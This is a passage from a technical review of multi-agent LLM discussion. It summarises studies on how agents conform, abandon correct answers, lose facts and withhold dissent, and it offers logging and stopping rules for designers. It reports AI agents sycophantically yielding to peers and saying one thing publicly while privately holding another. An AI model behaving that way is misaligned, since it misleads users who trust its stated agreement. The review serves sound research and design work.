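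These proportions depend heavily on the model. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so without this control a group of Qwen3-Plus agents would look far more conformist than it is. The wording of the request also matters. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, so the control should use the same wording as the discussion.

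Following the other agents helps only if they are right. In constructed cases with four peers, GPT-4o's accuracy was 6% when none of them was right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. Urging agents to think independently can therefore keep them from adopting right answers as well as wrong ones. When Hao and colleagues tried this with the fifth of agents most likely to switch, those agents adopted fewer of both, and their accuracy did not measurably improve. Asking agents to double-check can even increase errors. In BenchForm's runs with previously reliable agents, it cut Llama3-70B's error rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

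### The effect of repetition

An agent that switches to an answer others gave may be responding more to the repeated text than to the other agents. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six small open-weight models the same wrong answer six times and varied who seemed to be giving it. The models changed 66.5% of their right answers to wrong ones when the lines had no speaker, 57.4% when the lines came from six numbered people, and 79.4% when they came from a panel of expert professors. The rate was only 10.3% when the models were only asked to double-check, 19.7% when they read six neutral reminders, and 15.2% when the lines named an option that did not exist.

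A line without a speaker is not quite neutral, because a model may take it for a fact supplied by the user. That could explain why it had more effect than the same line from a numbered stranger. Still, most of the apparent conformity clearly did not require a group. An effect of repetition also fits a result in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), where adding participants who all gave the same wrong answer lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy, but adding participants whose answers differed had little effect. A designer can test for this effect by showing each distinct answer only once, however many agents gave it.

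Repetition spreads right answers too. In Hu and Qu's experiment, 63.1% of wrong answers became right when the repeated line was correct. Studies disagree about whether agents are easier to correct or to mislead. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported an agent's first answer and found that agents adopted right answers more readily (33%) than wrong ones (24%). *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports the opposite for unanimous groups, measured against groups with mixed answers. An agent that starts out wrong already sees the right answer in a mixed group, so unanimity may help it less.

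### Discussion compared with revising alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) included the comparison with unrelated text in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran groups of ten identical agents for three rounds on mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and on difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and econometrics (MMLU-Hard). In the second and third rounds, the agents either read the other nine agents' answers and reasons, read reasoning about other problems, or revised their own answers without reading anything new. A vote then decided the group's answer. The table gives the accuracy of the groups' answers and of a single agent answering once.

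| Model and questions | Single answer | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
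| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Discussion never did better than revising alone, and it used two to three and a half times as many tokens. It more than doubled Qwen's mathematics score compared with a single answer, but Qwen agents revising alone did slightly better, so comparing discussion only with a single answer would overstate its benefit. The differences for Llama could be due to chance, and every row except the first uses only 100 questions. All three models are also small by current standards.

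Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to three kinds of failure. In sycophantic conformity, agents adopt the most common answer uncritically. In contextual fragility, the added text disrupts an agent's own reasoning. In consensus collapse, at least one agent has the right answer but the vote selects another.

This evidence for conformity is weaker than it looks, because agents often agree without discussion. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents gave the most common answer of the previous round 85.5% of the time, but agents that never read each other's answers still agreed 81.7% of the time. Ministral agents agreed slightly less with discussion (83.5%) than without it (84.1%). Llama provides stronger evidence of conformity, because discussion raised its agreement in mathematics from 46.5% to 67.6% without making the group more accurate.

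Ministral's results in mathematics are the main evidence for fragility. Its agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading the others' replies, yet they agreed with one another less than agents revising alone did, so they were not simply following the majority. But each reply was limited to 350 tokens. On MMLU-Hard, the same limit made 82.2% of Ministral's answers unusable until the researchers raised it to 1,024. Some of the correct answers in mathematics may therefore have been lost because replies were cut off.

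Consensus collapse also happens when agents revise alone. After discussion, at least one Llama agent had the right answer to 48.7% of the mathematics problems and the group was right on 39.3%, a gap of about 9 points. When the agents revised alone, the gap was nearly 14 points. But discussion left fewer right answers to choose from. For all three models, the share of mathematics problems that at least one agent got right was 6 to 14 points lower after discussion than after revising alone.

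### Irrelevant text and plausible wrong reasons

The unrelated text in these experiments was coherent reasoning about other problems. It may have shown agents a useful method, which could explain why Qwen did best in mathematics after reading it. Ministral scored 17 points lower in mathematics after reading unrelated text than when it revised alone. In the other four cases, unrelated text lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, similar to the small effects that Becker and colleagues measured for irrelevant passages. None of these experiments used random text, so they don't show what effect it would have.

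A guessing agent usually gives an answer rather than random text, often with reasons that sound relevant. Hao and colleagues tested the effect of such reasons by having one peer present the same wrong answer in four ways. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
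| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General remarks that do not solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

General remarks made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer than a bare claim did, but made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to. A specific wrong argument was the most persuasive for all three models. Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary discussions. Some of the effect of the longer messages may also come from their length. Still, requiring every agent to justify its answer is risky, because an agent that is guessing then has to invent an argument. An agent without evidence will probably do less harm if its prompt allows it to say that it has none.

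### Whether agents that yield change their minds

Agents' own explanations do little to show why they abandon correct answers. Weng and colleagues asked two models about cases where the scripted agents appeared to have influenced them. Llama3-70B reported being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the models' internals instead. They used questions that require an intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model must work out that the country is Spain before it can answer Madrid. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without anyone mentioning Spain or Italy. Four models gave in on 8% to 90% of questions, mostly ones about people's birthplaces and universities.

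As each model began its second answer, Ni and Zou translated its internal activity into the words it was likely to produce. They checked how often the top 100 words included the intermediate fact behind the agent's original answer, and how often they included an unrelated fact. Among agents that had given in, the original fact appeared 85 percentage points more often than the unrelated one in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 to 24 points more often in two other models and only 3 points more often in Llama-3.1-8B. The fact was detectable in all four models when the agent could not see its own first answer, so they must have worked it out again from the question. Strengthening the fact in the model's internal activity brought Qwen3.5-4B back to its original answer in 41% of trials, compared with 8% for an unrelated fact, but had no effect in two other models.

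This does not prove that the agents still believed their first answer. A model may work out that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain just because the question mentions the building. The absence of a trace proves little either, since models told to report a given answer also showed little sign of the original fact. Hiding an agent's first answer raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of giving in from 8% to 89% but lowered Llama's from 90% to 71%, so designers should test their agents both with and without the first answer visible.

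Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite pattern in *Believed but Not Said*. Ten agents discussed a factual question for sixteen rounds while a few persistently supported a false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for its answer in an exchange hidden from the group. With three members supporting the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Without such members, almost no agents ended up with the false answer.

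When the researchers asked agents for their own view, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same, so the private answers were not just summaries of the discussion. Answering correctly beforehand also did not guarantee that an agent would resist the false answer. Two models each answered 85% of one question set correctly before the discussion, but one ended with the false answer on 25% of the questions it had answered correctly and the other on 80%.

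Differences in design may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Ni and Zou's agents faced a unanimous group, while the false answer in Huang and colleagues' experiment came from a minority. People tend to agree with a majority in public without changing their minds in private, whereas a minority tends to change their private views more than their public ones. Ni and Zou's agents also had to state an answer. Agents in an open chat could hedge or change the subject, and they did so in 58% of the turns in which they privately gave the false answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents that privately kept the true answer openly rejected the false one in 62% of their turns.

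"Private" also has a different meaning in each study. Huang and colleagues recorded what an agent writes when no other agent can read it, while Ni and Zou measured internal activity that may never lead to an answer. The findings are compatible, because an agent could write the false answer in private while its internal activity still carries a trace of the fact behind the right one. The written private answer matters more to a designer because it can serve as a vote. A secret final ballot should help when agents only go along with the group, but not when the discussion has persuaded them.

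More than one cause may be at work in the same discussion, so the table pairs each pattern with its most likely cause.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent changes its answer just as often when it reconsiders alone | Unstable answers, or a request that invites change |
| It changes to an answer that nobody else gave | Unstable answers, distrust of the group or disrupted reasoning |
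| Unrelated text of similar length has the same effect | A distracting prompt, or too little space for the reply |
| It switches after seeing others' answers, but not if each answer appears only once | Repetition |
| It switches mostly on hard questions, and less with each added ally | Uncertainty, which leads it to treat others' answers as evidence |
| It switches more often when the same answers carry a different label | Trust or distrust of the source |
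| It switches more often when its vote is public | Pressure to agree |
| It resists bare answers but switches after reading reasons | Persuasion, by good evidence or by a plausible mistake |
| It agrees in public but gives its original answer in private | Going along with the group without being convinced |
| It gives the false answer in private but avoids the subject in public | Persuasion that the transcript does not reveal |
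| Some agents keep the right answer but the group chooses another | The voting rule, or errors that the other agents share |
| The group's answer depends on who speaks first | An information cascade |
| Agreement grows over several rounds but accuracy does not | Sycophantic convergence, a drift towards agreement without better evidence |

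## Tracking agreement and lost dissent over several rounds

Agents that discuss a question for several rounds usually end up agreeing. The agent with the audit report may have convinced the agents that were guessing, or it may have given in to them, and the vote is unanimous either way. To find out whether extra rounds help, a designer has to track the answers and the evidence behind them from one round to the next.

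### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain assumptions discussion does not change how likely an agent is, on average, to be right. In their model, each agent holds a count for every option, and the chance that it gives a particular answer is that option's count divided by the total. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities each time.) After each round, the agent adds one to an option's count for every agent that chose it, including itself. If αₜ is an agent's list of counts after round t and cₜ is the tally of answers it has just read, then

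αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + cₜ.

The update treats all answers alike, whether they are right or wrong and whatever reasons come with them. The theorem also needs a symmetry condition, which is that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model that have the same documents and all read each other meet this condition at the start. If pₜ is the agent's chance of answering correctly, then

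E[pₜ | αₜ₋₁] = pₜ₋₁.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Its expected next value is always its present value.

For example, suppose three agents each hold a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, 1.8 of their three answers are right, which raises the count for the right answer from 3 to 4.8 and the total from 5 to 8. The average chance of being right stays at 4.8/8, or 60%. In a single discussion, however, each agent's chance of being right next time rises to 75% if all three answer correctly and drops to 37.5% if all three are wrong.

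The theorem concerns single agents, so the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. In this example, a majority of the three is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.2% after it. The benefit of having three agents comes from the vote, and discussion slightly reduces that benefit because the agents have all updated on the same answers and now tend to be wrong at the same time.

A group with one informed agent does not meet the symmetry condition. In the supplier example, suppose the informed agent has counts of 9 and 1 and each of the four guessers has counts of 5 and 5. After one exchange, the informed agent's chance of being right falls from 90% to 79%, while each guesser's rises from 50% to 53%. The average stays at 58%, and the majority vote's chance of being right hardly changes, from 65.0% to 64.4%. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for mixed groups, using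 a measure of the whole group's belief. If the guessers are less confident, with counts of 1 and 1, the average rises to 60%, so the martingale can fail when confidence reflects what each agent knows.

In experiments with five agents and seven question sets, voting without discussion had the highest average accuracy for both models that Choi and colleagues tested in full:

| Model | Single agent | Vote without discussion | Best of nine discussion formats |
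|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Discussion was slightly more accurate than voting on some question sets, such as medical questions for Qwen, but far less accurate on simple arithmetic. There, a vote of five Qwen agents was right 99% of the time, but when all the agents read each other's responses, accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. The model can explain a drop towards 81%, the accuracy of a single agent, because a vote is no more accurate than one agent once all the agents always agree. It can't explain a drop below that, so these discussions were probably worse than neutral.

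Choi and colleagues also tried a rule that stopped agents from changing a right answer once they had given it. This raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%. No real system can apply the rule, because it requires knowing the answer, but the result shows how much accuracy can be lost when agents abandon right answers. Two rules that real systems can use favoured the previous round's majority answer instead. They scored 74% to 76%, which was better than ordinary discussion but worse than the plain vote.

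### When a correct answer can spread

Hu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2025 theorem that Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set beside the martingale result. In Hu's model, agents don't count answers. They ask how probable each response would be under each possible explanation of the problem, and they multiply these probabilities together. With two suppliers that are equally likely to be better, this gives

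odds in favour of A = product over all responses z of P(z | A is better) / P(z | B is better).

This method applies Bayes' rule, as the weighted vote does, but to whole responses. A pure guess multiplies the odds of A by 1 and a quotation from the audit report in favour of A multiplies them by 9, so one informed response can outweigh any number of guesses.

The theorem requires a "correct seed", meaning that at least one of the first responses fits the true explanation better than it fits any false one. It also assumes that responses are independent given the explanation. Under these assumptions, the next round's expected accuracy is higher than it would be without the seed. Under some further conditions, the final answer is right more often than the initial vote.

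Both assumptions can fail in practice. If agents copy one another, the formula counts the same evidence several times, as the log-odds rule does. The theorem also assumes that agents recognise the seed as informative, and they can't give it its proper weight unless they do. Yoa and colleagues point out that the two theorems are compatible, since one describes groups in which every answer has equal standing and the other describes groups in which some response carries more information. The important questions for a real group are how often a right answer is present that the vote would miss, and how often the agents recognise it.

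Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, measured both. They define recoverable headroom, H, as the share of questions on which at least one agent is right at first but the majority is wrong. Let V be the share on which the first vote is right and N the share on which no agent is right. The gain from discussion over the first vote is then

G = H·R + N·I − V·L,

where R is the fraction of the headroom that discussion recovers, I the fraction of hopeless cases in which a right answer emerges, and L the fraction of correct votes that discussion spoils. Suppose that V is 70% and that H and N are 15% each. If discussion recovers 40% of the headroom, finds a new answer in 5% of the hopeless cases and spoils 5% of the correct votes, the gain is 6 + 0.75 − 3.5, or about 3 percentage points. If it spoils 10% of the correct votes, the group ends up slightly worse than the vote. The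 better the initial vote, the less damage a designer can afford.

Zhao and colleagues also derive a condition for recognition. If a group places 60% of its belief in the right answer, new evidence raises that figure only if more than 60% of the evidence supports that answer. An argument that favours the right answer less strongly than the group already does lowers the figure.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, four agents discussed each question for five rounds. The agents were copies of one model with slightly altered weights. The table follows two groups. The researchers used a different set of questions to choose members for each group who would complement one another.

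| Group and measure | Before discussion | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, vote is right | 72.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, at least one agent is right | 84.0% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, vote is right | 55.3% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, at least one agent is right | 70.0% | 59.7% | 59.3% |

The votes improved by 3 to 4 points, but in many cases the group lost its only right answer. By the fifth round, when the Qwen group's vote was wrong, no agent still held the right answer, so further discussion could help only if an agent came up with it again.

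Zhao and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from the final step, in which a model could review the agents' answers, by applying that step to the answers from every round. Across several groups and question sets, accuracy was 76.5% with the first answers and 78.5% with those from round three, so about two points came from the rounds in between. But the comparison did not include agents that revised their answers alone, and in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests such agents did at least as well as agents that talked to each other.

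The evidence that models can recognise good reasons is better. Zhao and colleagues held the candidate answers fixed and showed an agent a peer's reasoning with every mention of an answer removed. Correct reasoning moved both models towards the right answer more than wrong reasoning of the same length did. However, recognising good reasons was not always enough for a group to improve on its initial vote. On one mathematics set, all four OLMo groups had 3 to 6 points of headroom and still finished below their initial vote.

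### Measuring disagreements that collapse

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures of sycophantic convergence. Both start from disagreements in which at least one agent has the right answer. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of these disagreements that do not end with every agent giving the right answer. The negative agreement rate is meant to measure how often a single agent gives up a right answer from one round to the next while the group disagrees.

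The following log shows three agents, in the same order each time, answering six questions. The right answer is always A.

| Question | First answers | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B B | B B B | B B B |
| 2 | A A B | A A A | A A A |
| 3 | A B C | A B B | A B B |
| 4 | A A B | A B B | B B B |
| 5 | B B C | B B B | B B B |
| 6 | A A A | A A A | A A A |

Questions 1 to 4 start with a disagreement that includes the right answer, and only question 2 ends with everyone right, so the disagreement collapse rate is 75%. The first agent held the right answer during a disagreement six times before the final round and gave it up twice, so its negative agreement rate is 33%. The second agent's rate is 50%. Yao and colleagues' printed formula counts only cases in which no agent is right any longer. It would miss the second agent's switch on question 4, because the first agent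 still had the right answer, so it is better to calculate the rate from each agent's own answers.

A high collapse rate can occur without sycophancy. Question 3 counts as a collapse although the first agent never gave in. Agents that could not read one another's answers would also have a high rate, since they would seldom all reach the right answer on their own. The rate is informative only when compared with the rate for agents revising alone, which Yao and colleagues did not measure.

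In the experiments, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B agents talked in groups for five rounds without a judge. The collapse rate was 55% to 86% with two agents and 27% to 52% with three. Agents that gave up right answers more often also received higher sycophancy scores from another model (a correlation of 0.90). Some of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because the scoring model looked for agents that changed their responses to match the others, which is also how agents usually abandon right answers.

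Yao and colleagues then used prompts to set each agent's manner on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker", which disagrees readily, to "peacemaker", which puts harmony first. They recommend mixing the two. On commonsense questions, pairs of Qwen agents scored 83.6% without such prompts, 82.0% when both were peacemakers and 83.9% in the best of 45 combinations. The best of so many combinations would probably beat the default by chance. Pairs with one Qwen and one Llama agent scored 81.0% without prompts and from 79.0% to 82.1% with them, and did best when both were troublemakers rather than with a mixture. Making every agent agreeable is therefore a bad idea, but the evidence for any particular mixture is weaker, and a designer who wants one should test it on fresh questions. When a judge decided the outcome, the judge's own place on the scale made little difference.

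### Weaker agents in mixed groups

An agent may also lack the ability to use what it has read. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* combined three models of very different strength. Working alone on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini scored 83%, Llama-3.1-8B 56% and Mistral-7B 34%. The table compares a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
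|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |

Discussion harmed groups of three Llama agents even without a weaker member. Replacing one of them with Mistral, a weaker model, roughly doubled the loss from discussion on all three sets and also lowered the quality of the initial vote. When a weaker agent joined two GPT agents, the extra loss was only about 1 to 3 points, within the margin of error for samples of 100 questions repeated five times. In the last row, one stronger agent helped two weaker ones in mathematics and probably on MMLU.

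Across the groups, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the harmful changes were more common in the second round than in the first. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else held it. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff of 1 for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them. All three models are old and small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. A designer who adds a cheaper model to a group should still run the same comparison.

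### When agreement stops being confirmation

Deliberation can make agents slightly more accurate but much less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three identical agents on questions about knowledge, values and safety. In a control condition they call reflection, the agents revised their answers alone for the same number of turns. The table shows the results after three rounds for questions with a reference answer.

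| Model | Accuracy compared with the first vote | Unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (could be chance) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

The groups became slightly more accurate but were also unanimously wrong more often. A user who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled more often after a discussion than after three separate reflections. When a group started split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

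Batra and colleagues also used Kish's formula to calculate how many independent voters the three agents were worth. They ran twelve-round discussions and looked at questions on which the agents had disagreed at first. By the end, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents reflected separately. The corresponding correlations between the agents' correctness were at least 0.90 with discussion and 0.21 to 0.38 with separate reflection. In the last round, 94% to 99% of the discussing groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups, and few agents were still changing their answers.

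A group with few effective voters can still perform well. If the four guessers in the supplier example all adopted the informed agent's choice, the five agents would count as exactly one effective voter and the group would be right 90% of the time, its best possible result. The number of effective voters is a guide to how much weight to give the agreement. After twelve rounds, three matching answers from these models deserve about as much trust as one.

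### Dissent that agents keep to themselves

The transcript can also show more agreement than there is among the agents. The model by Mansuri and colleagues, introduced in connection with hidden profiles, tracks public statements and private answers separately. In this model, c is the rate at which agents withhold dissent, and a is the rate at which they then internalise the majority's answer.

The correction rate γ depends on two further behaviours, reconsidering and correcting. An agent that states its own answer reconsiders it with probability ρ if everyone else disagrees, and with a proportionally lower probability if only some do. It then reaches the right answer with probability r. This gives γ = ρ(2r − 1), because a fraction r of the reconsidered answers end up right and 1 − r end up wrong. If r is below one half, γ is negative and open disagreement does more harm than good. Otherwise,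 the threshold for c is γ/(γ + a), as before.

A designer can estimate these rates by asking each agent for a private answer in every round. Suppose that agents privately disagreed with the visible majority on 40 occasions and publicly sided with it on 24 of them, so c is 0.6. On 12 of those 24 occasions, the agent's private answer in the same round had also moved to the majority, so a is 0.5. Suppose also that, among agents facing disagreement, 35% of wrong answers became right and 15% of right answers became wrong. Then γ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The group withholds too much dissent, since c is about twice the threshold.

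As expected, agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. When Mansuri and colleagues switched off reasoning in the same models, withholding did not change consistently, but agents were slower to accept the majority's answer privately (a fell) and more likely to be won back by a correct minority (γ rose). The groups also gained more from discussion. These results seem to conflict with tests that exposed models to a wrong majority only once, where reasoning made them yield less. However, those tests counted only the wrong answers that models stated, whereas the gain from discussion also depends on wrong agents changing their minds.

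Reasoning models shared facts selectively, so their groups less often shared enough evidence to determine the answer, but they used that evidence better when they did. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern and gained more from discussion as a result.

The agents in these tests could share only one private clue per message and could not argue freely, which may have made it harder to persuade others. The model also predicts too few recoveries from a wrong start, because it does not account for the sudden appearance of a decisive fact. It is better at predicting which groups will gain more from discussion than how much they will gain. On MuSiQue, even the prediction of which groups would gain more was unclear.

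A whole group can hide a majority view in this way, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) gave 16 of 20 agents a private belief that opposed a policy and had the group discuss it. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents did not speak against the policy. The prompts encouraged them to fit in and hinted at others' opinions, but the figure was still 52% to 92% when both were removed. When one agent then openly objected and asked whether it was alone, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. The scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity, and the policies had no right answer. Still, the results give designers good reason not to rely on a single assigned dissenter to reveal hidden disagreement.

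### Facts that drop out of the discussion

A long discussion can lose the evidence it started with, as well as dissent. *The Deliberative Illusion* measured this by splitting the background of each issue into short factual statements and dividing them among agents. A model marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. After each round, a model listed the facts that still appeared in any agent's message. The table gives the share of critical facts that survived in discussions of news topics. In the first three rows, every agent read all the other agents' messages, and in the last row, each agent passed its message along a chain.

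| Model and layout | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, all connected | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3, all connected | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1, all connected | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1, chain | 69.5% | 39.1% | 27.3% |

The 72% loss mentioned earlier occurred in GPT-4.1 groups. Groups of every model lost facts in every round, so limiting the number of rounds would reduce the loss.

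These figures count what agents repeat in their latest messages. A fact from round one may still be in the transcript, so its absence from later messages matters most if the agents or the judge see only the latest round. Human annotators also agreed with the labels for critical facts only 77% of the time. The study's scores for individual agents are harder to interpret. They compare the facts an agent mentions with the ones it received at the start, so an agent that mentions a colleague's fact alongside its own gets a lower score than one that ignores it.

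The study tracked agreement with stance entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of agents taking each position. With logarithms to base 2, a group of five split three to two has an entropy of 0.97, and a unanimous group has an entropy of zero. Falling entropy is harmless when agents are converging because of new facts, but when the number of facts still in the discussion falls too, the agents are basing their agreement on less and less information.

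### What to log, and when to stop

The most useful log records the following after every round:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Each agent's public answer, and its answer to a private query | Reveals withheld dissent and shows who has really switched |
| Facts, calculations and specific objections that are new in this round | Shows whether anything except others' opinions could have changed an answer |
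| Earlier facts that no agent mentions any longer | Identifies evidence that the program should put back in front of the agents |
| On test questions, the accuracy of the vote and how often at least one agent is right | Shows how much headroom remains |
| On test questions, how often the group is unanimous and wrong, with discussion and with agents revising alone | Shows how far to trust agreement |

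The private query should stay out of the discussion so that it does not influence the next round. Agents' explanations for changing their answers are less useful than they appear, because much of the reasoning in a transcript may justify a choice the agent has already made. When Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had read their peers' responses but not yet written any reasoning, 49% to 65% of those that later changed their answers already gave the new answer. Under reflection, the figure was 13% to 35%.

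The designer should use results on the test questions to set the maximum number of rounds. If the vote stops improving after round two, or has no room left to improve, a third round adds only computation and risk. If the vote never does better than a vote among agents who revise alone, the designer should leave out the discussion. A round may look best by chance, so the designer should confirm the choice on a second set of questions.

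On a real question, nobody knows which answers are right, so the program has to rely on what it can observe. It should stop the discussion when agreement grows in a round that added no new fact, calculation or specific objection, because from then on agents are reacting to one another's opinions. Unanimity without new evidence is also a reason to stop, since later rounds are unlikely to change the answer.

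Suppose the agent with the audit report chooses supplier A and the four guessers choose B. In the first round, the informed agent quotes the report and one guesser moves to A. In the second round, nobody adds anything, but the informed agent moves to B. The program should then stop and discard the second round. A vote on the first round's answers would still choose B by three to two. The program should therefore give the stated facts to a fresh agent, as in the earlier test for hidden profiles, provided that such an agent has done better than the group on the test questions.

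## Deciding who speaks by confidence or abstention

Stopping a discussion early limits the harm from guesses, but a designer can also use the agents' confidence to try to keep guesses out from the start. An agent can state its confidence as a number, or a program can calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Either score can guide three decisions.

| Decision | Procedure |
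|---|---|
| Whether to hold a discussion | Collect a first answer with a confidence score. Accept the answer if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise start the discussion. |
| Which agents join | Collect a private answer and a score from every agent. Admit the agents whose scores are above a threshold, and fix a rule for ties and for cases in which nobody qualifies. |
| How much each agent counts | Use questions with known answers to convert scores into chances of being right. Weight the votes accordingly, or show the scores to the other agents. |

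### When a discussion is worth holding

Suppose that a first answer is right with probability c, and that discussion corrects a fraction r of wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of right ones. The expected gain from discussing is (1 − c)r − cs, which is positive only if

c < r/(r + s).

Results in *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) allow a rough estimate of this threshold. On a set of medical exam questions, a single agent was right 76.6% of the time. Discussion corrected a wrong answer on 11.9% of all questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 6.6%, so r was about 0.51 and s about 0.09. If these rates were the same at every level of confidence, discussion would raise expected accuracy whenever the first answer was less than about 86% likely to be right.

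*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, June 2026) tested a threshold of this kind. A first model estimated the probability that one statement in a student essay supported another, attacked it or was unrelated to it. Two debaters argued for the two most likely labels, and a judge chose the final label. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 that weights the three labels equally.

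| Rule | Pairs debated | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Debate if confidence is 0.70 or less | 332 | 84 | 48 | 0.585 |
| Debate every pair | 2,407 | 249 | 236 | 0.561 |

If both sets of changes come from the same debates, the 2,075 pairs above the threshold account for 165 improvements and 188 new errors. Debate helped where the first model was unsure and made results slightly worse elsewhere.

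The score was sensitive to the threshold, however. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of pairs debated from 14% to 48% and lowered the score to 0.571. Baba and Chudziak also chose 0.70 on the same pairs they used to report the result. The judge was a stronger model than the one that gave the first answers, and it scored 0.578 working alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from passing difficult cases to a better model, which a designer could check by sending those 332 pairs directly to the judge.

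Fan and colleagues argue that raw confidence is a poor trigger for discussion, because wrong answers often received scores as high as right ones. In their method, one agent answers, argues for an alternative and rates its confidence in both. A small neural network then uses the confidence score and 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and the type of question, to predict whether discussion is needed. They trained the network on two question sets and tested it on six others. The table shows accuracy on the three without images.

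| Questions | One agent | Always discuss | Discuss if confidence is below 0.8 | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 86.8% | 89.5% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3% | 76.4% | 72.6% | 84.8% |

iMAD used about 70% fewer tokens than discussing every question. Its lead in mathematics came entirely from the discussions it skipped. On 11.3% of questions, skipping preserved a right answer that discussion would have spoiled, while on 2.9% it missed a correction. The confidence rule might have done better with a threshold tuned to this model, since Fan and colleagues took the value of 0.8 from earlier work.

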